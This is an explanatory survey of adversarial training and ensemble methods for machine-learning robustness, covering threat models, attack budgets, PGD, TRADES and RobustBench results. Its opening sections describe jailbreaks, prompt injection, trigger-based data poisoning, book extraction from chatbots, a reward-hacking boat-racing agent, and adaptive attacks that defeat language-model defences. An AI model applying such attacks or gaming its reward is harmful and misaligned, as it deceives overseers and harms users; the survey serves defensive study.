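# Adversarial training and ensemble methods for reducing machine-learning risks

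## The failures these techniques target and how protection is measured

Adversarial training and ensemble methods are techniques for making machine-learning systems fail less often. Adversarial training trains a model on inputs, or against opponents, designed to make it fail. Ensemble methods combine several models so that one can make an error without the whole system failing. Engineers apply both to image classifiers, language models, and the models that score other models during training.

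A trained model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. An image classifier, for instance, takes in the brightness values of a picture's pixels and outputs a score for each possible label. Training uses examples whose right answers are already known. For each example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the model's output is as a single number, which is high when the output is badly wrong and near zero when it is right. The training program then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

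The same calculation also works on the input. With the weights held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows how to change a picture to increase the loss. Many attacks start from this gradient.

### What goes wrong

Models make some errors without any special cause. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Even the best model therefore mislabels about one image in 200. Researchers first built ensembles to reduce this ordinary kind of error.

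The 99.5% holds for test photographs that resemble the training photographs. A model can do much worse on unfamiliar inputs, even without an attacker. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), mentions that blur or pixelation can cause errors in programs that locate a person's joints in an image.

Models are harder to protect when someone deliberately looks for their failures. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, which Zhao and colleagues reproduce, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon, while a person still sees a panda. The alteration can also be physical. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes black and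 white stickers that defeated a road-sign classifier, and printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade face recognition or pass for someone else. Similar attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it.

An attacker can also poison a model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents pairing a trigger with gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text,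 so a large amount of clean text did not weaken the attack as earlier work had assumed it would.

A model can also leak information. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, asked commercial chatbots to continue the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the book almost word for word, without a jailbreak. Most of the team's experiments, across eleven copyrighted books, recovered a tenth of the text or less. A training set may contain private medical records as well as published books. A model's outputs or internal values can also reveal a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or ethnicity, that its developers wanted to keep out of a decision.

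The last kind of failure arises during training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and a reward signal scores them. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, using the game's points as the reward. The boat ended up circling in a lagoon, hitting the same few targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, yet it outscored human players on average. Getting a high score by exploiting errors in the scorer instead of doing the task well is called reward hacking. Developers of language models often use a reward model as the scorer. Because this is itself a model, trained on human preferences, it also has errors that can be exploited.

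Reward hacking and adversarial examples both involve a search for places where a model is wrong. If a search can find an error, that error can matter a great deal, even if it is so rare that no ordinary user would ever encounter it.

### Two remedies and a short history

Adversarial training uses the search for attacks to strengthen the model. During training, a program generates attacks against the current model, labels them with the correct answers, and trains the model on them. As the model changes, the old attacks become less effective, so the program generates new ones. This is a min-max problem, because training minimises the loss that the worst permitted alteration can cause. The process is meant to leave fewer errors for a real attacker to find, but it may only reduce errors of the kind that the training attack searches for.

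An ensemble tries to outvote its members' errors rather than correct them. It averages the members' outputs, counts their votes, or treats disagreement among them as a warning. These methods depend on the members being wrong on different inputs. If five models make the same error, all five vote for the same wrong answer. Attackers make this problem worse because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an input built to fool one model frequently fools another, even one with a different design and training data.

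The word "adversarial" also appears in generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. One network produces artificial images, a second tries to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. The aim is to generate convincing images, whereas adversarial training aims to make a model resistant to attack. Methods for protecting private attributes resemble both, because developers train a model against a second network that tries to recover the attribute.

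Ensembles are an older idea than adversarial training. In 1990 Lars Kai Hansen and Peter Salamon showed that separately trained neural networks, combined by voting, could make fewer errors than a single network. In 1996 Leo Breiman published bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which trains each member of the ensemble on a different random resample of the data.

Attacks became prominent later. Vassilev and colleagues trace adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group showed how easily they fooled deep image classifiers. In 2014 Goodfellow, Szegedy and Jonathon Shlens introduced a fast one-step attack and an early form of adversarial training. Aleksander Mądry's group strengthened adversarial training in 2017 by using a multi-step attack.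 Other researchers proposed dozens of rival defences in these years, but most did not last. Much of the field's current vocabulary comes from working out why they failed.

### Stating what the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little unless it specifies the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call for every defence to include a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they know and what they are allowed to change. They argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute.

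In some settings any wrong label serves the attacker, but in others the attacker needs a particular one. A malware writer, for example, wants the detector to label the malware harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may include numerical scores or just the final answer. Black-box access is the more realistic assumption for a commercial service, but Carlini and colleagues tell defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They take this from cryptography, where designers publish the algorithm and keep only a key secret. A defender may likewise keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system, but a secret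 design meets neither condition.

The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much the attacker may change. A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Under the usual budget for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, the attacker may move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the full range. (The budget is a fraction because programs rescale pixel values to lie between 0 and 1.) If δ is the list of changes, the condition is

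max |δᵢ| ≤ ε,

which mathematicians call a bound on the ℓ∞ norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 such numbers. The attacker may shift all of them at once, each in whichever direction does more damage, and so a change that is faint at every point can still move the model's output a long way.

The budget is kept small so that the right answer should stay the same everywhere within it. This mostly holds, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested people on the altered CIFAR-10 images that its best model got wrong and found that they misread many of them too. The right answer for such images is in doubt, so a perfect score may be impossible for any model.

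The budget also excludes some attacks, such as a sticker on a road sign, which changes a few pixels by a large amount. Carlini and colleagues concede this, and that passing the test does not make a model safe in the real world. They defend the small-change budget as a minimum test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers as well. Other settings need other limits. For poisoning, the natural budget is the number of documents the attacker can plant, and for malware it is the requirement that the altered program still do its damage.

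### The measures, and why they flatter the defence

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. Work on language models mostly reports attack success rate, because a jailbreak or an injection has no single correct label to preserve.

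The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at ε = 8/255. An attacker therefore succeeds on roughly one in five of the images that the model originally classified correctly. Attacks can often reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing, so 75% is a large gain. However, the model's clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best undefended model. Reporting only robust accuracy hides this loss, which may outweigh the gain where attacks are rare.

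Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on the test set and counting the correct answers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the right answer for every permitted alteration. It is harder to measure because nobody can check every alteration. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, note that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known, even for neural networks with a single layer.

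Random sampling does not help much either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, yet a determined attacker might find it directly.

Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search, and count what survives. The two possible outcomes of the search differ in what they prove. If it finds an adversarial example, the model certainly fails on that input. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have been too weak. Every miss by the attack counts in the defender's favour, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. A certificate, meaning a proof that a prediction cannot change within a stated limit on the attacker, errs in the other direction and gives a lower bound:

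certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy.

Using several different attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, provided the evaluator combines their results input by input. Suppose one attack breaks 20 images out of 100 and a second breaks 20 others. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 80%, but an attacker could use whichever works on each image, so the correct figure is 60%. AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench figures, follows this rule. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes the test, which runs four attacks and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds.

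### Adaptive attacks

Even a good standard test can badly overestimate a model's robustness when a defence happens to interfere with the test. The classic example is gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients that attacks use to find adversarial examples. The usual attacks then fail, even though the adversarial examples still exist.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a defence's measured robustness can fall under stronger attacks. The defence feeds noisy copies of an image, at several resolutions, into one network and combines predictions from several of its layers, rather than from separately trained models. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a plain multi-step attack with many more steps. The team then replaced the defence's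 unusual rule for combining predictions with a simple average, built adversarial examples against that simplified copy, and transferred them to the original, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many runs to cancel out the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and further tuning and a second attack reduced it to about 11%.

Each of these steps came from examining the particular defence to find what was blocking the attack, and none required a new idea. Attacks tailored in this way are adaptive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The RobustBench team had anticipated the difficulty and excluded randomised models from its leaderboard, on the grounds that no standard test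 handles them reliably.

Attackers also make mistakes. An earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues contained wrong results because a bug allowed alterations ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, who helped design the defence, found the error.

Some simple checks can reveal a weak evaluation. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that attacks do better as the budget grows, and that an attack with access to gradients beats one without. If the attack without gradients does better, something is probably masking the gradient. They also warn against testing an adversarially trained model only with the attack used in its training, since the model may have adapted to that attack.

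Language-model researchers had to relearn much of this. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which used fixed lists of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of those defences relied on training against attacks, so weak tests can overstate the protection from adversarial training too.

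Adaptive testing used to need scarce expert labour, which partly explains why so many papers skipped it. Papers now have less reason to skip it because AI agents can do some of the work. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed new attack algorithms by themselves. The best one succeeded in 100% of test cases against a language model adversarially trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. The agents had developed this algorithm on unrelated models. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence.

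## Adversarial training of classifiers, step by step

Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low under the worst alteration the budget allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this goal as a formula:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the alteration and L for the loss. The average is over the training data. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization.

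If the inner maximum were close to zero on every input, the model would resist every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large neural network. Training instead runs an attack and uses the result, so the protection depends on how good that attack is.

### One training step

A single step of multi-step adversarial training goes like this:

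1. The program draws a batch of training images, often 128 of them, and shifts each pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
2. It holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and moves every value a short distance in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It projects the result back into the budget, so that any value more than ε away from its original returns to the limit.
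4. It repeats the climb and the projection k times.
5. It computes the loss on the altered images, using the original correct labels, and updates the weights to lower that loss.

It is not obvious that the last step works, because the worst alteration depends on the weights, and an update that fixes one alteration might make another worse. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, shows that for smooth functions the program can treat the worst alteration as fixed while it computes the update. Mądry and colleagues point out that the theorem's conditions do not quite hold here, since neural networks are not smooth everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Their evidence that the method works anyway is that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training in their experiments.

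### A worked example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a linear classifier with three inputs. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 otherwise. In this example, the weights are w = (1, −2, 0.5), the input is x = (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), the correct label is +1, and the budget is ε = 0.2.

The sum is 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. Since the label is +1, this is also the margin, the amount by which the classifier is right. To lower it, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by the full 0.2. The worst input is therefore (0.4, 0.3, 0.2). Its margin is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the classifier gets it wrong.

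For a linear classifier there is a shortcut:

worst-case margin = margin − ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + |w₃|) = 0.6 − 0.2 × 3.5 = −0.1.

Now the trainer updates the weights on the worst input. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), and a step size of 1, the update multiplies this input by 1/(1 + e^margin), which is 0.525 here, and adds the result to the weights. The new weights are about (1.21, −1.84, 0.60). The margin on the original input rises to 0.78. The weights' absolute values now add up to 3.66, so the worst-case margin becomes 0.78 − 0.73, or about +0.05, and the classifier gets this example right for every permitted alteration.

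An ordinary update on the unaltered input would have raised the original margin slightly more, to 0.79, but the worst-case margin only to 0.02. The ordinary update leaves larger weights (their absolute values add up to 3.82), which let the attacker lower the margin by more. The adversarial update shrinks the large negative weight by more, because the attacker relied on it most.

With three inputs, the attacker needs a large budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that the attacker can move the sum further when there are more inputs. If n inputs have weights of average size m, an attacker with budget ε can move the sum by ε × m × n. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image and the usual budget of 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its positive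 and negative effects mostly cancel. They tested a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### From one attack step to several

For a linear classifier, the direction of attack is the same everywhere, so one jump to the edge of the budget finds the worst input. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same jump to neural networks:

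x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

They named it the fast gradient sign method. It treats the network as linear near the input and needs only one gradient calculation. Their adversarial training took half of the loss from clean images and half from these altered ones. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, this cut one type of network's error rate under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. The error rate on clean images also fell slightly with adversarial training, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so in 2014 the method looked like a way to improve ordinary accuracy as well.

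The weakness of the one-step attack is that networks are not linear. Over a long enough jump the loss curves, and the gradient at the starting point no longer shows where the worst input lies. Mądry and colleagues therefore took several short steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = project[ xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ) ],

where α is the length of a step. This attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Seven steps could move a pixel value by 14/255, so the attack has room to change direction, and the projection keeps it within the rules.

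They also checked whether PGD gets stuck at weak solutions by running it from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images. The runs ended at many different alterations, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

Their CIFAR-10 results are dated, but they show what the method could do at the start. A network that reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training reached 87.3% with adversarial training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Networks trained on the one-step attack at this budget showed no robustness to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

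### TRADES and the price of robustness

The fall from 95.2% to 87.3% raises the question of how much clean accuracy a trainer should give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without any attack. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across it and change the predicted label.

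Accuracy on unaltered inputs and robustness to attack can conflict. In a toy example, a line is divided into bands of width ε, with labels that alternate from band to band. A classifier that has learned the bands perfectly makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker can defeat it every time. A classifier that always answers "positive" is useless because it is wrong half of the time, but an attacker cannot raise its error. Its robust error is therefore 50%, compared with 100% for the perfect classifier. Real images are not arranged like this, so the example shows that a conflict is possible but not how large it is for photographs.

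Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise the average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) × max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's output f from its value on the clean image. The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms, and a larger weight makes the model more robust. The second term does not use the correct label, so a trainer can also apply it to unlabelled images. The attack cannot start from the clean image, because the two outputs are identical there and the gradient is zero, so the program first adds a tiny amount of random noise.

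Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on a small network for CIFAR-10 and tested each version with a 20-step attack:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by about 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only 6 points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On handwritten digits, the trade-off almost disappears, probably because the task is easier, and clean accuracy stays above 99% throughout.

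On a larger network with a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. In later tests of this TRADES model, running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 reduced robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, but AutoAttack, which combines different kinds of attack, reduced it to 53.08%. The conjecture about PGD was too strong, but adversarial training lost only about three points under better tests, while many rival defences lost nearly all their robust accuracy.

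### What the attack steps cost

For each batch, ordinary training makes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with k attack steps takes about k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. A run that would take one day takes about eight days with seven attack steps and eleven days with ten. Zhang and colleagues similarly remark that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. TRADES takes slightly longer still because its update also needs the clean images.

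With a single attack step, the factor falls to two. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared methods on a small network, ResNet-18, under the same settings. One-step training from a random starting point reached 42.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Two ten-step methods reached 47.7% and 49.5%, with about the same clean accuracy. Losing five to seven points may be acceptable for a team that would otherwise lack the compute for adversarial training.

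The bigger danger is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model's robustness to multi-step attacks collapses within a few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The one-step attack always jumps to the edge of the budget. A network can lower its training loss by reshaping its loss surface so that the point the attack reaches is harmless, while alterations elsewhere in the budget still fool it. In effect, the network learns gradient masking. The training figures then look excellent because the only attack in use has stopped working. A trainer can catch the collapse by periodically running a multi-step attack on held-out images.

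Zhao and colleagues looked for the training images responsible for collapse. They sorted each batch into four groups by the model's confidence in its predictions and doubled the budget to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when they doubled it for the highest-confidence images. Doubling it for the lowest-confidence images, most of which the model already misclassified, made collapse more likely. In a second experiment, they divided each batch into 32 groups and cut the budget to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group. Clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points.

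Their method therefore gives each image its own budget, between 4/255 and 12/255, with larger budgets for images that the model classifies confidently. When the model misclassifies an attacked image, the method also changes the training target to push down the most likely wrong label. This one-step method reached 59.3% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for an earlier one-step method, and used about a tenth of the computation of the multi-step methods. The 59.3% is not comparable with AutoAttack figures, because the two ten-step methods in the same comparison each lost nearly six points when the test changed from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack.

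### Robust overfitting

Multi-step training also overfits, but more slowly and less dramatically. At some point, robust accuracy on new images starts to fall even though the loss on attacked training images is still decreasing. The network has learned to resist attacks on the particular images it trained on. This decline may not show up in clean accuracy. In the comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the robust accuracy of one ten-step method under 50-step PGD fell from 53.5% at its best epoch to 52.6% at its last, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.0% to 82.3%.

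The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. The only added work is the extra testing. Goodfellow and colleagues used a version of this in 2014. Their clean validation error had levelled off, so they decided when to stop by using the error on attacked validation images, which was still changing.

Weight averaging also adds little computation. The program keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current weights. This copy is a running average in which fluctuations from individual updates partly cancel out, and the trainer uses it as the final model. The RobustBench tables, which Croce and colleagues maintain, contain one pair of models trained with and without averaging. With averaging, robust accuracy was 62.54% instead of 61.56%, and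 clean accuracy was 91.23% instead of 90.56%.

More training images help far more than either of these. A network is less able to reach a low loss by memorising images when it trains on many different ones. The extra images can be real photographs or the output of a diffusion model, a program that generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. The following CIFAR-10 models come from the May 2026 copy of the RobustBench tables, at ε = 8/255. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is a multiplier for the width.

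| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| TRADES (2019), WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| No added images (2020), WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Added photographs (2020), WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 100 million generated images (2021), WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Images from better diffusion models (2023), WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
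| Highest robust accuracy (2024), WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two 2020 models with the same network give the clearest comparison because they come from the same paper. Adding photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six, whereas changing the TRADES weight can only raise one by lowering the other. Generated images then improved robustness about as much as real ones. With them, a small 18-layer network reached 58.50% robust accuracy, more than the 70-layer network reached without added images. The later gains are harder to attribute because training recipes changed along with the data.

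### The current record

The highest robust accuracy in the CIFAR-10 table is 73.71%, from a model with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. That model comes from the 2024 scaling-law study that also tested people on altered images. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is half as large, at 4/255. The highest robust accuracy there is 59.68%, from a model with a clean accuracy of 78.62%. An ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0.00% on both tests.

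Bunzel and the RobustBench table give different robust accuracies for another model, which uses a technique called MeanSparse to suppress small variations in a network's internal values after training has finished. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel gives 75.28%, which would be a higher record, while RobustBench gives 73.10%. On ImageNet, the figures for the MeanSparse model are 62.12% in Bunzel and 58.92% in RobustBench. The difference is probably because RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks as well as AutoAttack. The lower figures are more trustworthy because any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.

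Robust models have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones partly because the most accurate ordinary classifiers use different network designs. Bunzel therefore also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The gap has narrowed over time. Robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%.

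A rough calculation shows when adversarial training is worth the loss of accuracy on clean images. Suppose that all errors are equally harmful and that attacks on an undefended model always succeed. The best undefended CIFAR-10 model classifies 99.5% of clean images correctly and no attacked ones, while the most robust model classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 7% of inputs come from attackers. With the ImageNet figures, the threshold is about 17%. Few services face attack rates that high, so adversarial training is usually justified only if successful attacks are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

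The top of the leaderboard has not changed since 2024, and much of the newer work starts from smaller networks and makes smaller gains. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) tested a new loss function against TRADES on the same network and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 55.19% to 55.79%, with about equal clean accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component that strengthens some of a network's internal signals and weakens others. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, it improved a combined score over several attacks by 4.99%, with a modest drop in clean accuracy. Such a component can be added to existing training methods, so it may still help when the trainer also has more data, but a gain on a small network may not carry over to a large one.

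*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model that makes random choices as it runs and had no adversarial training. This is numerically higher than the RobustBench record of 73.71%, but the figures are not comparable because RobustBench does not accept randomised models. The new model was tested with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averages the gradient over 20 runs. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which also relied on random noise, did well under AutoAttack and then failed against adaptive attacks. Until someone tests the new model against adaptive attacks, 73.71% remains the better-supported record.

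## Why adversarially trained classifiers remain partly vulnerable

The most robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still fails on about 26% of images under attack, and the most robust ImageNet network fails on about 40%, even though both saw attacked images throughout training. This may be partly because, for some data, no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust.

### Accuracy against robustness

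Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with this property. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that depends on the weak features. An attacker who can shift every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can move the average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time.

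A cleverer classifier does not escape the problem. On unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the weak ones in about 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of those cases wrong, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of them. Under attack, the two contradict each other in 95% of cases, and now the strong feature is right. But these inputs look just like the earlier ones, so the classifier still follows the weak features at least four times out of five. Its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general,

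robust accuracy ≤ [p / (1 − p)] × clean error,

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. A clean accuracy of 96% allows a robust accuracy of up to 76%. Adversarial training gives up the weak features altogether and scores 95% on both measures. More data would not change any of this, because the proof holds even for someone who knows the exact distribution.

The theorem concerns an invented distribution, and the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is probably milder for photographs. People recognise photographs accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, so a much better compromise than the one today's networks achieve must be possible. Extra training images have also raised clean and robust accuracy together, which could not continue for long if the two strictly conflicted. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when the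 training set was small, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it with the full training set.

Better training objectives help a little too. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified borderline training images, which a network classifies correctly but an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can flip. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly affected robustness and could improve clean accuracy, while weakening them on the other images badly damaged robustness. The paper's method uses weaker attacks on the borderline images and adds a loss term that encourages predictions to change smoothly between altered copies of an image. Compared with standard multi-step training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 47.94%.

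The trade-off returns on a larger network, though, where a second version of the method gained another 0.3 points of robust accuracy over the first but lost almost five points of clean accuracy.

### The need for more data

Even where a classifier can be both accurate and robust, finding it may take far more training examples than finding one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and each coordinate of a point carries noise of about d^(1/4). If the noise is not much larger than this, a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number needed for robust accuracy grows as ε²√d, where ε is the most an attacker can change each coordinate.

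The linear classifier from the worked example shows where this comes from. Let the weights be the average of n training examples, each multiplied by its label. Every weight then equals its true value plus leftover noise of about d^(1/4)/√n, and the typical margin is about d. On ordinary inputs the noise in the weights mostly cancels out. An attacker prevents the cancellation, because an attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the noise adds about d × d^(1/4)/√n to that sum. The classifier survives only if

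ε × d × d^(1/4)/√n < d, which means n > ε²√d.

Using a different learning algorithm does not avoid this problem. Schmidt and colleagues proved that any algorithm, with any kind of model, has an error close to 50% under attack if it is trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples.

Their experiments showed the same pattern. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. On handwritten digits, accuracy under attack was around 90%, with little gap between training and test images. Nearly all the pixels in these digit images are black or white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes most small alterations. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on photographs.

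More data can largely overcome this limit. Extra photographs or generated images can supply many of the missing examples, and they do not need human labels. Wang and colleagues extended the two-cloud model and proved that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap.

### Changes that training left out

Adversarial training may do little against image changes that the training attack does not produce. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built an ImageNet test from attacks that the defended models had not trained on, including four new ones. Existing defences gave little protection against these attacks. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformation, which warps an image as if it were printed on rubber, sometimes even made networks more vulnerable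 to other changes.

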